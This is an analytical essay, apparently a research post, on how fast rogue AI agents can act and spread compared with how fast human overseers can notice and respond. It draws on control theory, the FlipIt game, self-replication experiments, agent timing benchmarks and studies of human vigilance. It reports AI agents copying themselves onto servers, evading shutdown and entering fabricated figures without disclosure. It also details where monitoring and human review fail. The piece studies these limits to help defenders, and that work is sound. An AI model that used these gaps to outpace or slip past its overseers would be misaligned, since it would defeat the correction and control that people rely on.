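With no delay, any correction stronger than the growth (k greater than a) brings the stock back to its target. That condition is not enough when there is a delay, and *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) proves that no choice of k works once the delay τ reaches 1/a. A quantity that grows at rate a doubles every 0.69/a hours, so the delay must be less than about 1.44 doubling times. If the gap doubles every hour, staff whose figures are 87 minutes old cannot stabilize the stock, whether their corrections are strong or weak.

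The proof starts at the edge of stability, where the gap swings back and forth at some frequency ω without growing or shrinking. Substituting this swing into the equation gives a = k cos(ωτ) and ω = k sin(ωτ). Dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/a, so τ = arctan(ω/a)/ω. The arctangent of a positive number is smaller than the number itself, so this τ is less than 1/a.

The stronger the correction, the shorter the delay it can work with. If a gap doubles every hour, a correction 10% stronger than the growth works with a delay of up to 81 minutes. That limit falls to 52 minutes for a correction twice as strong as the growth, and to 24 minutes for one five times as strong. Staff who ship out a surplus very quickly keep shipping after it has gone, because their old figures still show it. They create a shortage, notice it late and overcorrect again. A gentle correction avoids this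 but has trouble keeping up with the growth, and once the delay exceeds 1.44 doubling times, no correction strength works.

The staff could do better by allowing for the shipments already on their way. *Finite-dimensional predictor-based feedback stabilization of a 1D linear reaction-diffusion equation* (2015) shows that correcting for past interventions in this way can work at any delay. But the staff would need an accurate model of how the gap grows, since any error in the forecast grows with it. Such a model seems hard to get when nobody yet knows why an agent is misbehaving, and harder still if the agent changes its methods.

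The limit doesn't apply to a complete shutdown, which works however late it comes because its strength doesn't depend on an old measurement. The staff can revoke the agents' permission to buy without knowing whether the surplus is a hundred crates or ten thousand. The delay still leaves them with whatever surplus built up before the shutdown, but they can correct it as slowly as they like because it is no longer growing.

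The delay limit mostly doesn't apply to a hunt for rogue copies of an agent either. The number of copies can't fall below zero, so a purge that overshoots still removes them all, though it may also disrupt machines that had no copy. The limit is therefore mainly a problem for operators who want to correct a system without stopping it.

### Broomsticks, a jet and a reactor

Control engineers have long studied these limits, partly because nobody can switch off an aircraft in mid-air. Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, lectured on them in 1989. The printed version, *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), begins with a broomstick balanced on a hand. Its tilt grows at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the length of the stick, so a short stick falls faster than a long one. People's eyes, nerves and arms can follow movements of up to about two cycles a second,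 and balancing becomes much harder with sticks shorter than a foot and a half.

A better technique can't remove this difficulty. Stein relies on a result of Hendrik Bode's, which implies that feedback can make a system less sensitive to slow disturbances only by making it more sensitive to others. This added sensitivity is greater for more unstable systems. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the engineer to a ditch-digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

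Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, an error in its pitch grew at a rate of 6 per second, so it doubled about every 0.12 seconds. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. The computers were much quicker than a pilot, but the flexing of the airframe and the computers' sampling rate limited them to frequencies less than seven times the growth rate, while his rule of thumb is at least ten. Several teams tried and failed to find a controller with the usual safety margins, and Bode's result explains why. The jet needed an exemption from the normal specification, but completed 374 test flights without an accident.

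Steering becomes impossible once the response delay reaches 1.44 doubling times. Under the rule of ten, operators who want a comfortable margin need to respond about ten times faster than that, within roughly a seventh of a doubling time. If a fault doubles every hour, that is under nine minutes.

Stein also stresses that a controller of limited strength can hold an unstable system only near its resting point, because beyond a certain distance even full effort is too little. The same is true of people cleaning up after a spreading agent. Suppose a team can clean 50 machines an hour, and the number of infected machines would otherwise double every hour. When N machines are infected, the infection grows by about 0.69N an hour, so the team gains ground only if fewer than about 72 machines are infected. An unchecked agent that starts on one machine passes that threshold after about six hours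 and ten minutes. Doubling the size of the team raises the threshold to about 144 machines, which gives the team one more hour.

The worst of Stein's cases is the Chernobyl reactor. At low power, steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. In April 1986, while the operators were preparing an electrical test, the power fell far below the permitted minimum. To maintain power, they withdrew all but six to eight control rods, although the regulations required at least thirty. They also disabled circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When the test began and steam built up, the power controller drove in every available bank of rods as fast as they would go. Power still rose to an estimated hundred times the reactor's rated capacity.

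Stein estimates from the final surge that the power was doubling roughly every 0.4 seconds. That rate corresponds to balancing a ten-foot broomstick, which is fairly easy. A good controller could have handled the instability, but this one had too little strength left and its rods moved too slowly. Stein argues that the automatic shutdown would have had time to save the plant, even quite late in the night, if the operators had not been able to disable it.

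### FlipIt

An intruder can also return through the same security hole an hour after a company has contained it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this contest as a game between an attacker and a defender for control of one resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can seize the resource at any time by making a move. Each move has a cost, and players find out who is in control only when they move. A player's score is the fraction of time they are in control minus the cost of their moves.

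In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals from a random starting point. Suppose an agent retakes a server every minute and an engineer resets it every hour. The chance that a reset falls between any two successive moves of the agent is one in sixty. When it does, the engineer holds the server for half a minute on average before the agent takes it back. The engineer therefore has control for half of one-sixtieth of the time, about 0.8%, or 30 seconds in each hour. In general,

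slower side's share = slower side's rate / (2 × faster side's rate)

If the agent moved every second instead of every minute, the engineer's share would fall to about 0.01%. Moving sixty times faster would add less than one percentage point to the agent's share, which was already close to 100%. The engineer would gain far more from extra speed.

| Engineer resets the server every | Engineer's share against an agent that moves every minute |
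|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 5% |
| 2 minutes | 25% |
| 1 minute | 50% |
| 30 seconds | 75% |
| 6 seconds | 95% |

No engineer could work by hand at the pace shown at the lower end of this table, but software might. Van Dijk and colleagues saw great promise in virtual machines, which a company can rebuild from a clean image much more cheaply than it can reinstall a physical computer.

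Frequent resets could even persuade an attacker to give up. If a break-in costs the attacker as much as ten minutes of control is worth, and resets come more often than every twenty minutes, the average break-in no longer pays for itself. AI may weaken this defence. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an experimental worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, which runs its language model on the computers it has taken over. Each new infection costs the attacker nothing, so resets give the attacker little reason to stop.

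Timing matters as well as rate. If the defender resets at regular intervals, an attacker who learns when the last reset happened can predict the next one and move right after it. The attacker then has control nearly all the time without moving any faster than the defender. The defender can prevent this by resetting at random. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one, so the attacker does best to ignore it and move at regular intervals. Boyd wanted irregularity for much the same reason.

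The defender does so badly in the first example because each reset leaves the agent's way in open. Suppose the engineer finds and closes the only way in after three days. Even if the agent controlled the server for 99% of that time, its share falls to about 10% over a month and less than 1% over a year, because it never gets back in. If there are five ways in and the engineer closes one at each hourly reset, the agent is out after five hours, whether it acts every minute or every millisecond. To keep getting back in, it would have to find new ways in faster than the engineer closes them.

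A fix of this kind has to remove the intruder as well as close the security flaw. In one variant of the game, the defender can either patch a machine, which takes few resources, or reinstall its software, which takes more. Only reinstalling works against an intruder who used a flaw that nobody else knew about.

The game also measures the wrong thing when an attacker needs control only briefly. Van Dijk and colleagues apply it to attackers who want to keep control of a system rather than complete a single mission. An engineer who controlled the system 95% of the time would still leave the agent three minutes in every hour, which is plenty of time to copy a customer list.

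### Does an agent's reach really double?

The alarming numbers all come from the doubling model, which assumes an agent that makes working copies of itself. Ordinary malware has done this for decades. Guan and colleagues cite WannaCry, a worm that encrypted the data on hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017. If it began on one machine, reaching that many took more than seventeen doublings. But each such worm carried a fixed set of attack methods, and patching the flaws it exploited was enough to stop it.

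In 2024 METR described the "rogue replication" threat model, in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. The following year the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides the job into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them elsewhere and remaining there. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. But RepliBench scored the tasks separately and never tested whether a model could do the whole job. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems still could not combine such abilities over long periods in the real world.

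By May, Air and colleagues had combined the main steps. In their tests, an AI model broke into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. The copy could then do the same to another server. One chain passed through three servers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The most successful model that could copy itself did so in a third of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, up from 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. But Opus had no access to its own weights and was installing a different, publicly available model, so its success rate doesn't carry over to the next generation of copies.

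A chain in which each copy makes one more copy and then stops grows by one copy at a time rather than doubling. If every copy had kept going, with each attempt taking 54 minutes and one in three succeeding, the number of copies would have doubled about every two hours and ten minutes. After ten hours there would have been about 25 copies, not a thousand. At a success rate of 6%, which a larger model in the same study achieved on the third server of a chain, one doubling would take more than ten hours, so an agent's failures can slow its growth as much as slow hardware would.

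Air and colleagues argue that copies made every 30 to 60 minutes would appear faster than people could find and remove them, and they cite a median detection time of ten days for companies. That pace is worrying, but it couldn't continue for anywhere near ten days. At one doubling per hour, ten days would bring 240 doublings and more copies than there are atoms in the Earth. Growth slows as the agent runs out of machines it can use. In the laboratory, the targets lacked normal defences and the agent knew where to find them, but each target needed the kind of processor that AI models run on. Air and colleagues think finding suitable targets would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The number of machines an agent can reach may therefore matter more than how quickly its first copies double.

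Guan and colleagues got less dramatic growth from a worm that had to choose its own targets. They ran it fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common weaknesses. It spread to an average of 20.4 machines, through about five generations of copies. If growth was steady, the worm doubled about every day and a half, but the network is too small to distinguish exponential growth from several other kinds. More troubling, the worm used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Patching one flaw would close one route without stopping the worm, which makes a permanent fix much harder than it was with WannaCry.

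An even slower agent might be harder to contain. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic which suggest that small models may be only months away from spreading across cheap devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Small models can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. A ten-hour response would be much shorter than that, but nobody is on call for a television box, and the agent could not be shut down from one central point. The response could take months, so the ratio T/d could be higher than for an agent that doubles every hour in a closely watched data centre.

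An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting, and finds a substantial gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints. That judgement rests on RepliBench and one other study from 2025. The experiments of May and June 2026 have since closed part of the gap, but they haven't shown an agent that keeps spreading when it has to find its own resources and defenders try to find and remove it.

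Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, though models' success when told to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A criminal who releases a worm on purpose doesn't need the AI to try to replicate unprompted, so the doubling model is most relevant to deliberate attacks. For an agent that goes wrong during ordinary work, like the one in the storage case, it is still better to assume that harm adds up or happens once.

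## How fast AI agents act

The agent in the storage case deletes one database per second. An agent that checks the result of each action before choosing the next is usually slower than that, and often slower than a person doing the same thing by hand. But agents can finish some whole jobs in roughly an eighth of the time a person needs.

### One turn of the cycle

An agent works in turns. The model reads its input, which may be a screenshot, a file or the output of the last command. It then generates text in *tokens*, which average about three-quarters of a word, and some of those tokens form a command to a tool. The software around the model runs the command, waits for the result and adds it to the input for the next turn. Sometimes the agent also waits for a person.

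*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. On OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with a medium amount of reasoning took an average of 268 seconds and 32.5 steps per task, or about 8.2 seconds per step. It generated an average of 4,125 tokens per task, or about 127 per step.

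Generation speed depends on the model and on the company that serves it. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, recorded a newer model from the same family, Gemini 3.8 Flash, taking 12.52 seconds over 1,501 tokens, which is about 120 tokens per second. At that speed, 127 tokens take just over a second. Carrying out an action and capturing the new screenshot typically takes another two or three seconds, so one step breaks down roughly like this:

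| Part of the step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Generating 127 tokens | 1.1 |
| Carrying out the action and capturing the result | 2 to 3 |
| Everything else: sending and reading the screenshot, delays at the service, pauses the agent asks for | 4 to 5 |
| Whole step | 8.2 |

A service that generated tokens ten times as fast would save about one second of the eight, and even instant generation would make this agent only about 1.15 times as fast. With low reasoning effort, the same model generated only 29 tokens per step and still took 8.8 seconds. Generation speed matters much more when a model reasons at length. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, generated 1,501 tokens for a single move in a board game.

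Speeding up the computer doesn't necessarily help either. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection to the desktop, which cut the delay from two or three seconds to between 2 and 28 milliseconds. Screenshots then arrived before the application had reacted. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot that didn't show it. The model did nothing for 5.8 seconds, then asked for another screenshot. The faster connection could make the whole task take longer, because the models had not been trained at that pace.

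### Agents and people on the same tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and ran four agents on every task. On the tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, so they were about 8.5 times as fast.

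The agents also took 96.4% fewer actions, so each of their actions took about three times as long as a human one. They were still faster overall because each action did much more of the work. An agent would write an entire file in one action, while the recording software counted each phrase a person typed as a separate action. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, including slides and logos that the people made by clicking around in design software. METR explains its own figure of "several times faster" similarly.

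The agents were faster but less reliable, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it entered made-up but plausible amounts in a spreadsheet without saying so. Comparing only the successful runs probably overstates the agents' speed advantage, since the tasks they can finish tend to be the ones that suit a program. Checking and fixing AI output also takes time, which is partly why freelancers who handed a whole task to an AI tool worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used no AI.

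Some of those agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and agents have improved much since then. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% on their selection of OSWorld tasks, taking about 90 seconds per task. The human reference score on the benchmark is 72.4%. On a harder set of tasks, Astra with more reasoning scored 75% and took about 15 minutes per task.

People are still faster at some ordinary tasks. In *ClawBench* (2026), which covers 153 everyday online tasks, people needed a median of 266 seconds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed 593 and Qwen 3.5 needed 621. Sonnet reached the half-hour limit on 17% of its attempts. Its median run used 61 browser actions, about one every ten seconds, which is close to the pace of the desktop agent above. An agent that has to look at a page before every click can't save time by doing many things at once.

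Tang and colleagues tested 27 people and a range of models on 50 tasks that kept running while they chose each action. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded 72% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. On the web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closed, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%. People probably did worse there because they needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules.

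An engineer's work on an unfamiliar problem under time pressure is much more like the web tasks than the games, because physical speed helps very little in a ten-minute investigation.

### The wait for a person

All of these figures leave out the time an agent spends waiting for its operator. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions at Anthropic, which makes Claude, worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Citing the study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) gives the same figure specifically for interactive sessions, in which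 a person steers the agent.

The gain from speeding up one part of a process depends on how much of the total time that part takes. If it takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If an agent works for 20% of a session and waits for the other 80%, p is 0.2. An infinitely fast model would reduce p/s to zero and make the whole session 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8). Removing the wait without speeding up the model would make the session five times as fast (1/0.2). Cutting the wait by a quarter would speed up the session as much as an infinitely fast model would.

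According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops. As a rough example, if those 45 seconds were a fifth of the cycle, the agent would then wait three minutes for an answer. A model that worked instantly would shorten the cycle from 3 minutes 45 seconds to 3 minutes, while an agent that didn't have to ask would shorten it to 45 seconds.

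An agent may be waiting because its operator is answering another agent or has gone to lunch, so the 80% figure does not mean that Anthropic's employees lose four-fifths of what their agents could produce. The figure also comes from one company that uses agents unusually heavily, and it is weak evidence about agents that run in the background without anyone steering them.

Waiting for people lets them direct the agent's work, though. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. An agent that stops waiting has to decide more of what to do itself or rely on earlier instructions. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so experts can reduce the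 waiting somewhat and still do the planning.

Some users already let their agents run much longer than 45 seconds. The Decoder reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's stretches of work lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

While an agent waits for approval, its operator can refuse the action. A company that removes this wait may get a fivefold speed-up, but it also moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop at best. This takes only a change in the permission settings, not a faster model, and the people who make the change are usually trying to get more work done, not thinking about how they would stop the agent.

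### One operator, many agents

One operator can run several agents at once, but the operator's attention limits how much they finish. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. One person can keep six agents busy, and together they finish 30 pieces of work an hour. With twelve agents, each piece of work takes 24 minutes instead of 12 because it spends the extra time waiting for the operator. Output stays at 30 an hour, and faster agents wouldn't raise it, because the operator can't answer more than 30 requests an hour.

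An agent with a serious problem waits in the same queue as agents with minor requests. One Anthropic engineer compared handling these requests to looking after children, where the child who wants a juice box opened sounds just as alarmed as the one who is bleeding. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, says this happens because agents know too little about what their operators are doing to judge when an interruption is worthwhile. Operators who have learned that most requests are minor may be slow to respond to a serious one.

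People cannot read everything their agents write. Hochstein cites an estimate from the Anthropic study of how long employees would need to read one week of their own agents' output at 250 words per minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, finance staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Those 424 hours of reading amount to about 8.5 million tokens. A single model running nonstop at 120 tokens per second could write them in under 20 hours, because it writes about 22 times as fast as a person reads.

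Anthropic's employees have responded by spending more effort on managing their agents and reading less of their output. According to Fortin, the share of interactive sessions spent on building and running tools for managing agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and employees now have 8,500 standing instructions for their agents, up from a few hundred a year earlier. Agents don't have to wait for answers that are already in these instructions, but the instructions go out of date. One employee kept getting requests for company t-shirts and mugs because an old document still had their name on it.

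Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, compares a person's attention to a lock in a computer program, which only one process can hold at a time. He recommends letting agents work with little supervision and reviewing their finished work in batches. Fortin, whose company sells a tool for managing agents' requests, similarly suggests reading finished work once or twice a day. This is sensible advice for getting more done, but it makes the operator slower to catch an agent that goes wrong. If one goes wrong just after the morning review, nobody will look until the afternoon.

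Copies of an agent have coordination costs of their own when they share a job. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes, of which 20 can't be split up, and each copy adds a minute for dividing the work and merging the results. With n copies, the time in minutes is

20 + 80/n + n

Nine copies finish in about 38 minutes. Forty copies take 62 minutes, because they spend 40 minutes coordinating to save a few minutes of work. These coordination times are invented, and real ones vary enormously by task. Deleting 200 databases needs almost no coordination, while redesigning a database that other programs rely on needs a great deal.

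Running parallel copies of an unreliable agent can bring the first success sooner, even though no copy acts any faster. If an attempt at breaking into a server takes an hour and succeeds one time in ten, a single agent needs ten hours on average. Ten copies that try independently have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds within the first hour. Adding more copies pushes that chance toward certainty, but success still takes at least an hour. This advantage holds as long as failed attempts don't raise the alarm.

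### Thinking longer or acting sooner

A model that reasons for longer may choose better, but it acts later. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off in high-frequency trading and in Street Fighter, a fighting game. It found that giving up some quality for a faster answer could improve results, and that the best balance differed between tasks. Adjusting that balance raised the win rate in Street Fighter by up to 80% and the daily yield from trading by up to 26.52%. Both figures are best cases, from settings chosen because they reward quick answers.

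When a test measures an agent's speed in clock time, the result depends on the server as well as the model. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) avoids this by measuring time in tokens. In its Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of games, each game advances at a fixed rate whether or not the model has finished reasoning. A model that generates twice as many tokens takes twice as long to act, whatever hardware it runs on.

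Tang and colleagues used the same idea and compared three clocks. The first froze the task while the model reasoned, the second advanced the task by one second for every 64 tokens, and the third ran in real time. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks on the frozen clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% in real time. Even at the token clock's steady and fairly ordinary generation speed, the time spent reasoning more than halved the model's success rate.

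More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was frozen. Under time pressure, the effect depended on the model. On the token clock, Claude Opus 5 did better with low effort than with high (44% against 30%), while the Chinese model Kimi K3 did better with high effort than with low (36% against 24%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 16% to 8% in real time when it reasoned more. The models were also bad at stopping their reasoning in time. In the board game mentioned above, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that it had ten seconds to move, but it kept rechecking the coordinates and ran out of time.

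Very fast models have the opposite problem. Jev 1.13, which returns a decision directly instead of writing text, responds in under a second but completed only 8% of the tasks on all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra with high effort, which is slower but far more capable, completed 36%. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tests models on decisions about text that keeps changing, and deducts points for decisions that are wrong or out of date. On this test, however, Jev scored 9 points higher than Astra with low effort, although its accuracy without a time limit was 37.5 points lower.

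In the same benchmark, switching off reasoning made two models faster, but only the one that stayed accurate improved its timed score. Terra became 0.77 seconds faster at the median and still had 81.9% untimed accuracy, and its timed score rose to 55.5%. Luna became 1.13 seconds faster but lost 46.4 points of untimed accuracy, and its timed score fell to 30.9%.

When the task waits for the agent, as most office work does, speed and quality often go together. With low reasoning effort, the Gemini model in the first example took 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6%. Medium effort cut the time to 268 seconds and raised the score to 57.6%. The low-effort version used slightly fewer tokens per step but wasted whole steps, for example by repeatedly trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations. But the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% with either setting and took twice as long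 with medium effort.

*BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of biological images, reports similar results. Runs that scored badly took a median of 21 minutes, while those that scored well took 10. Harder tasks may explain some of that difference, but even among runs of the same task, the longest scored no better than the shortest. A long run often means that the agent is stuck. Operators would therefore tend to have less time to stop an agent that is working well than one that is struggling.

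### Writing a program instead

An agent can take more than one action per step, so even eight-second steps may be too fast for a person to follow. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) tested agents on 100 small games that could run in real time, in slow motion or with pauses, and found large gaps in their ability to react. When the strongest agents were free to write code, however, they wrote programs that removed the need to watch and react in real time.

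In the storage case, an agent that chose each deletion separately, at 8.2 seconds per step, would need about 27 minutes to delete 200 databases. The engineer who stopped it after 20 minutes would save more than 50 of them. If the agent instead wrote a short script, it would need only one step, and the deletions would then run as fast as the storage system allows.

An agent can act faster by running a script, but it doesn't check what is happening while the script runs. A simple script that deletes databases can't detect that somebody has started to investigate, or switch to a new method if an engineer changes a password halfway through. The agent then has to read the error, work out what happened and write another script, in steps that take several seconds each. Its throughput is highest when nobody is resisting, and every effective countermeasure returns it to this slower pace.

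## How long people take to notice, investigate and respond

In the storage case, the engineer took most of the twenty minutes to detect the problem, investigate it and get permission. Larger organisations also need *triage*, in which staff sort incoming alerts and choose which to investigate. A driver can go through all of these stages in a few seconds, but companies often take months.

### Taking over from a machine

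Some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It measures takeover time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. One analysis it discusses found an average of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

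Some drivers take much longer than these averages. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which drivers who faced no emergency took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control. A car that allowed everyone the average time would give many drivers too little. But if the car asks very early, drivers may mistake the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

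Takeover time can also end before the driver understands the situation. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Braking is no harder physically in heavy traffic, so they probably spent the extra second working out what the other cars were doing. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) points out that drivers need more time after taking over to fully understand the situation, especially if they had been typing or watching a video.

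A driver's response time of a few seconds is close to the best case for a human, because the driver has years of practice, hears a clear alarm and can see the problem through the windscreen. An engineer who gets an alert about an agent may have to reconstruct dozens of steps from a log.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

An operator on the loop may have to notice a problem without an alarm. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double steps, and found that they missed more of these steps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes on a monotonous task. Over time, people also react more slowly to the targets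 they do notice.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or information about how well the watcher was doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about whether watchers get worse at telling a target from the background or want stronger evidence before they report one. Klein and Feltmate add that some may stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations in the data.

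People also miss rare things for reasons unrelated to tiredness. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A leading explanation, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), is that people who seldom find a target demand more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

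Caruso and colleagues also review experiments in which telling people after every image whether they were right made the problem worse, because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In a set of seven attempted remedies, only one raised detection. The researchers inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the long stretches of rare ones, but this also produced more false alarms.

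If reading an agent's logs works like searching images, an agent that goes seriously wrong in one session out of a hundred is hard to supervise, because problems are rare enough that its reviewer stops expecting them but still happen every few days.

### Watching an agent at work

Most people who use agents don't watch them continuously. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely followed an agent's work in real time, and some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Someone watching for long runs would miss an agent that did the wrong thing quickly and competently.

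Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check an agent's finished work. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of the cases where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

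Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Those who caught it also spent more of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading. A company that measures reviewers by how many tasks they complete would therefore tend to reward those who miss errors.

Visible failures were much easier to deal with, but they had little lasting effect on how carefully people checked. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples were small and some tasks were far harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

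*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that working with agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving. Users also lose track of what the agent is doing, and over time they get less practice at the work itself. The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves people the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice that would have prepared them. The paper adds that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users may teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

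Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for its user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the user also has to keep in mind. That difference is real, but their evidence of a lasting decline in skill comes largely from other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who used agents often were no better or worse at fixing hidden errors. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the errors, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The experiment lasted a single session, so it couldn't reveal a slow loss of skill, and the claim that using agents erodes skill is plausible but unproven. Such a loss would be serious, because the experiment suggests that people rely on skill to catch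 errors.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer finds them. This would also make errors less rare, much like the bursts of frequent targets in the search experiments.

### Sorting the alerts

Companies can use software to watch for trouble, but someone still has to check its alerts. Security analysts investigate them one by one, and most are false alarms, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

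Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and one goes seriously wrong. Its monitoring software flags that session but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. An analyst therefore has about 100 false alarms and one real alert to review, which takes nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each. If all the alerts are waiting when the analyst starts, and nothing marks the real one as urgent, it waits more than eight working hours on average. About 1% of the alerts are real, and when people searched images for targets that were equally rare, they missed 30% of them.

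If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sessions, the average wait would fall to under an hour. That would save more time than any analyst could by reading faster. But software that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more real problems.

AI companies face this problem on a much larger scale. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, after other software has filtered and summarised the flags. Spending ten minutes on every flagged transcript would require about 420 full-time employees. Filtering makes the job possible, but people see only about one flag in 2,000 and will not respond to a serious case that a filter wrongly discards.

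### Intruders in company networks

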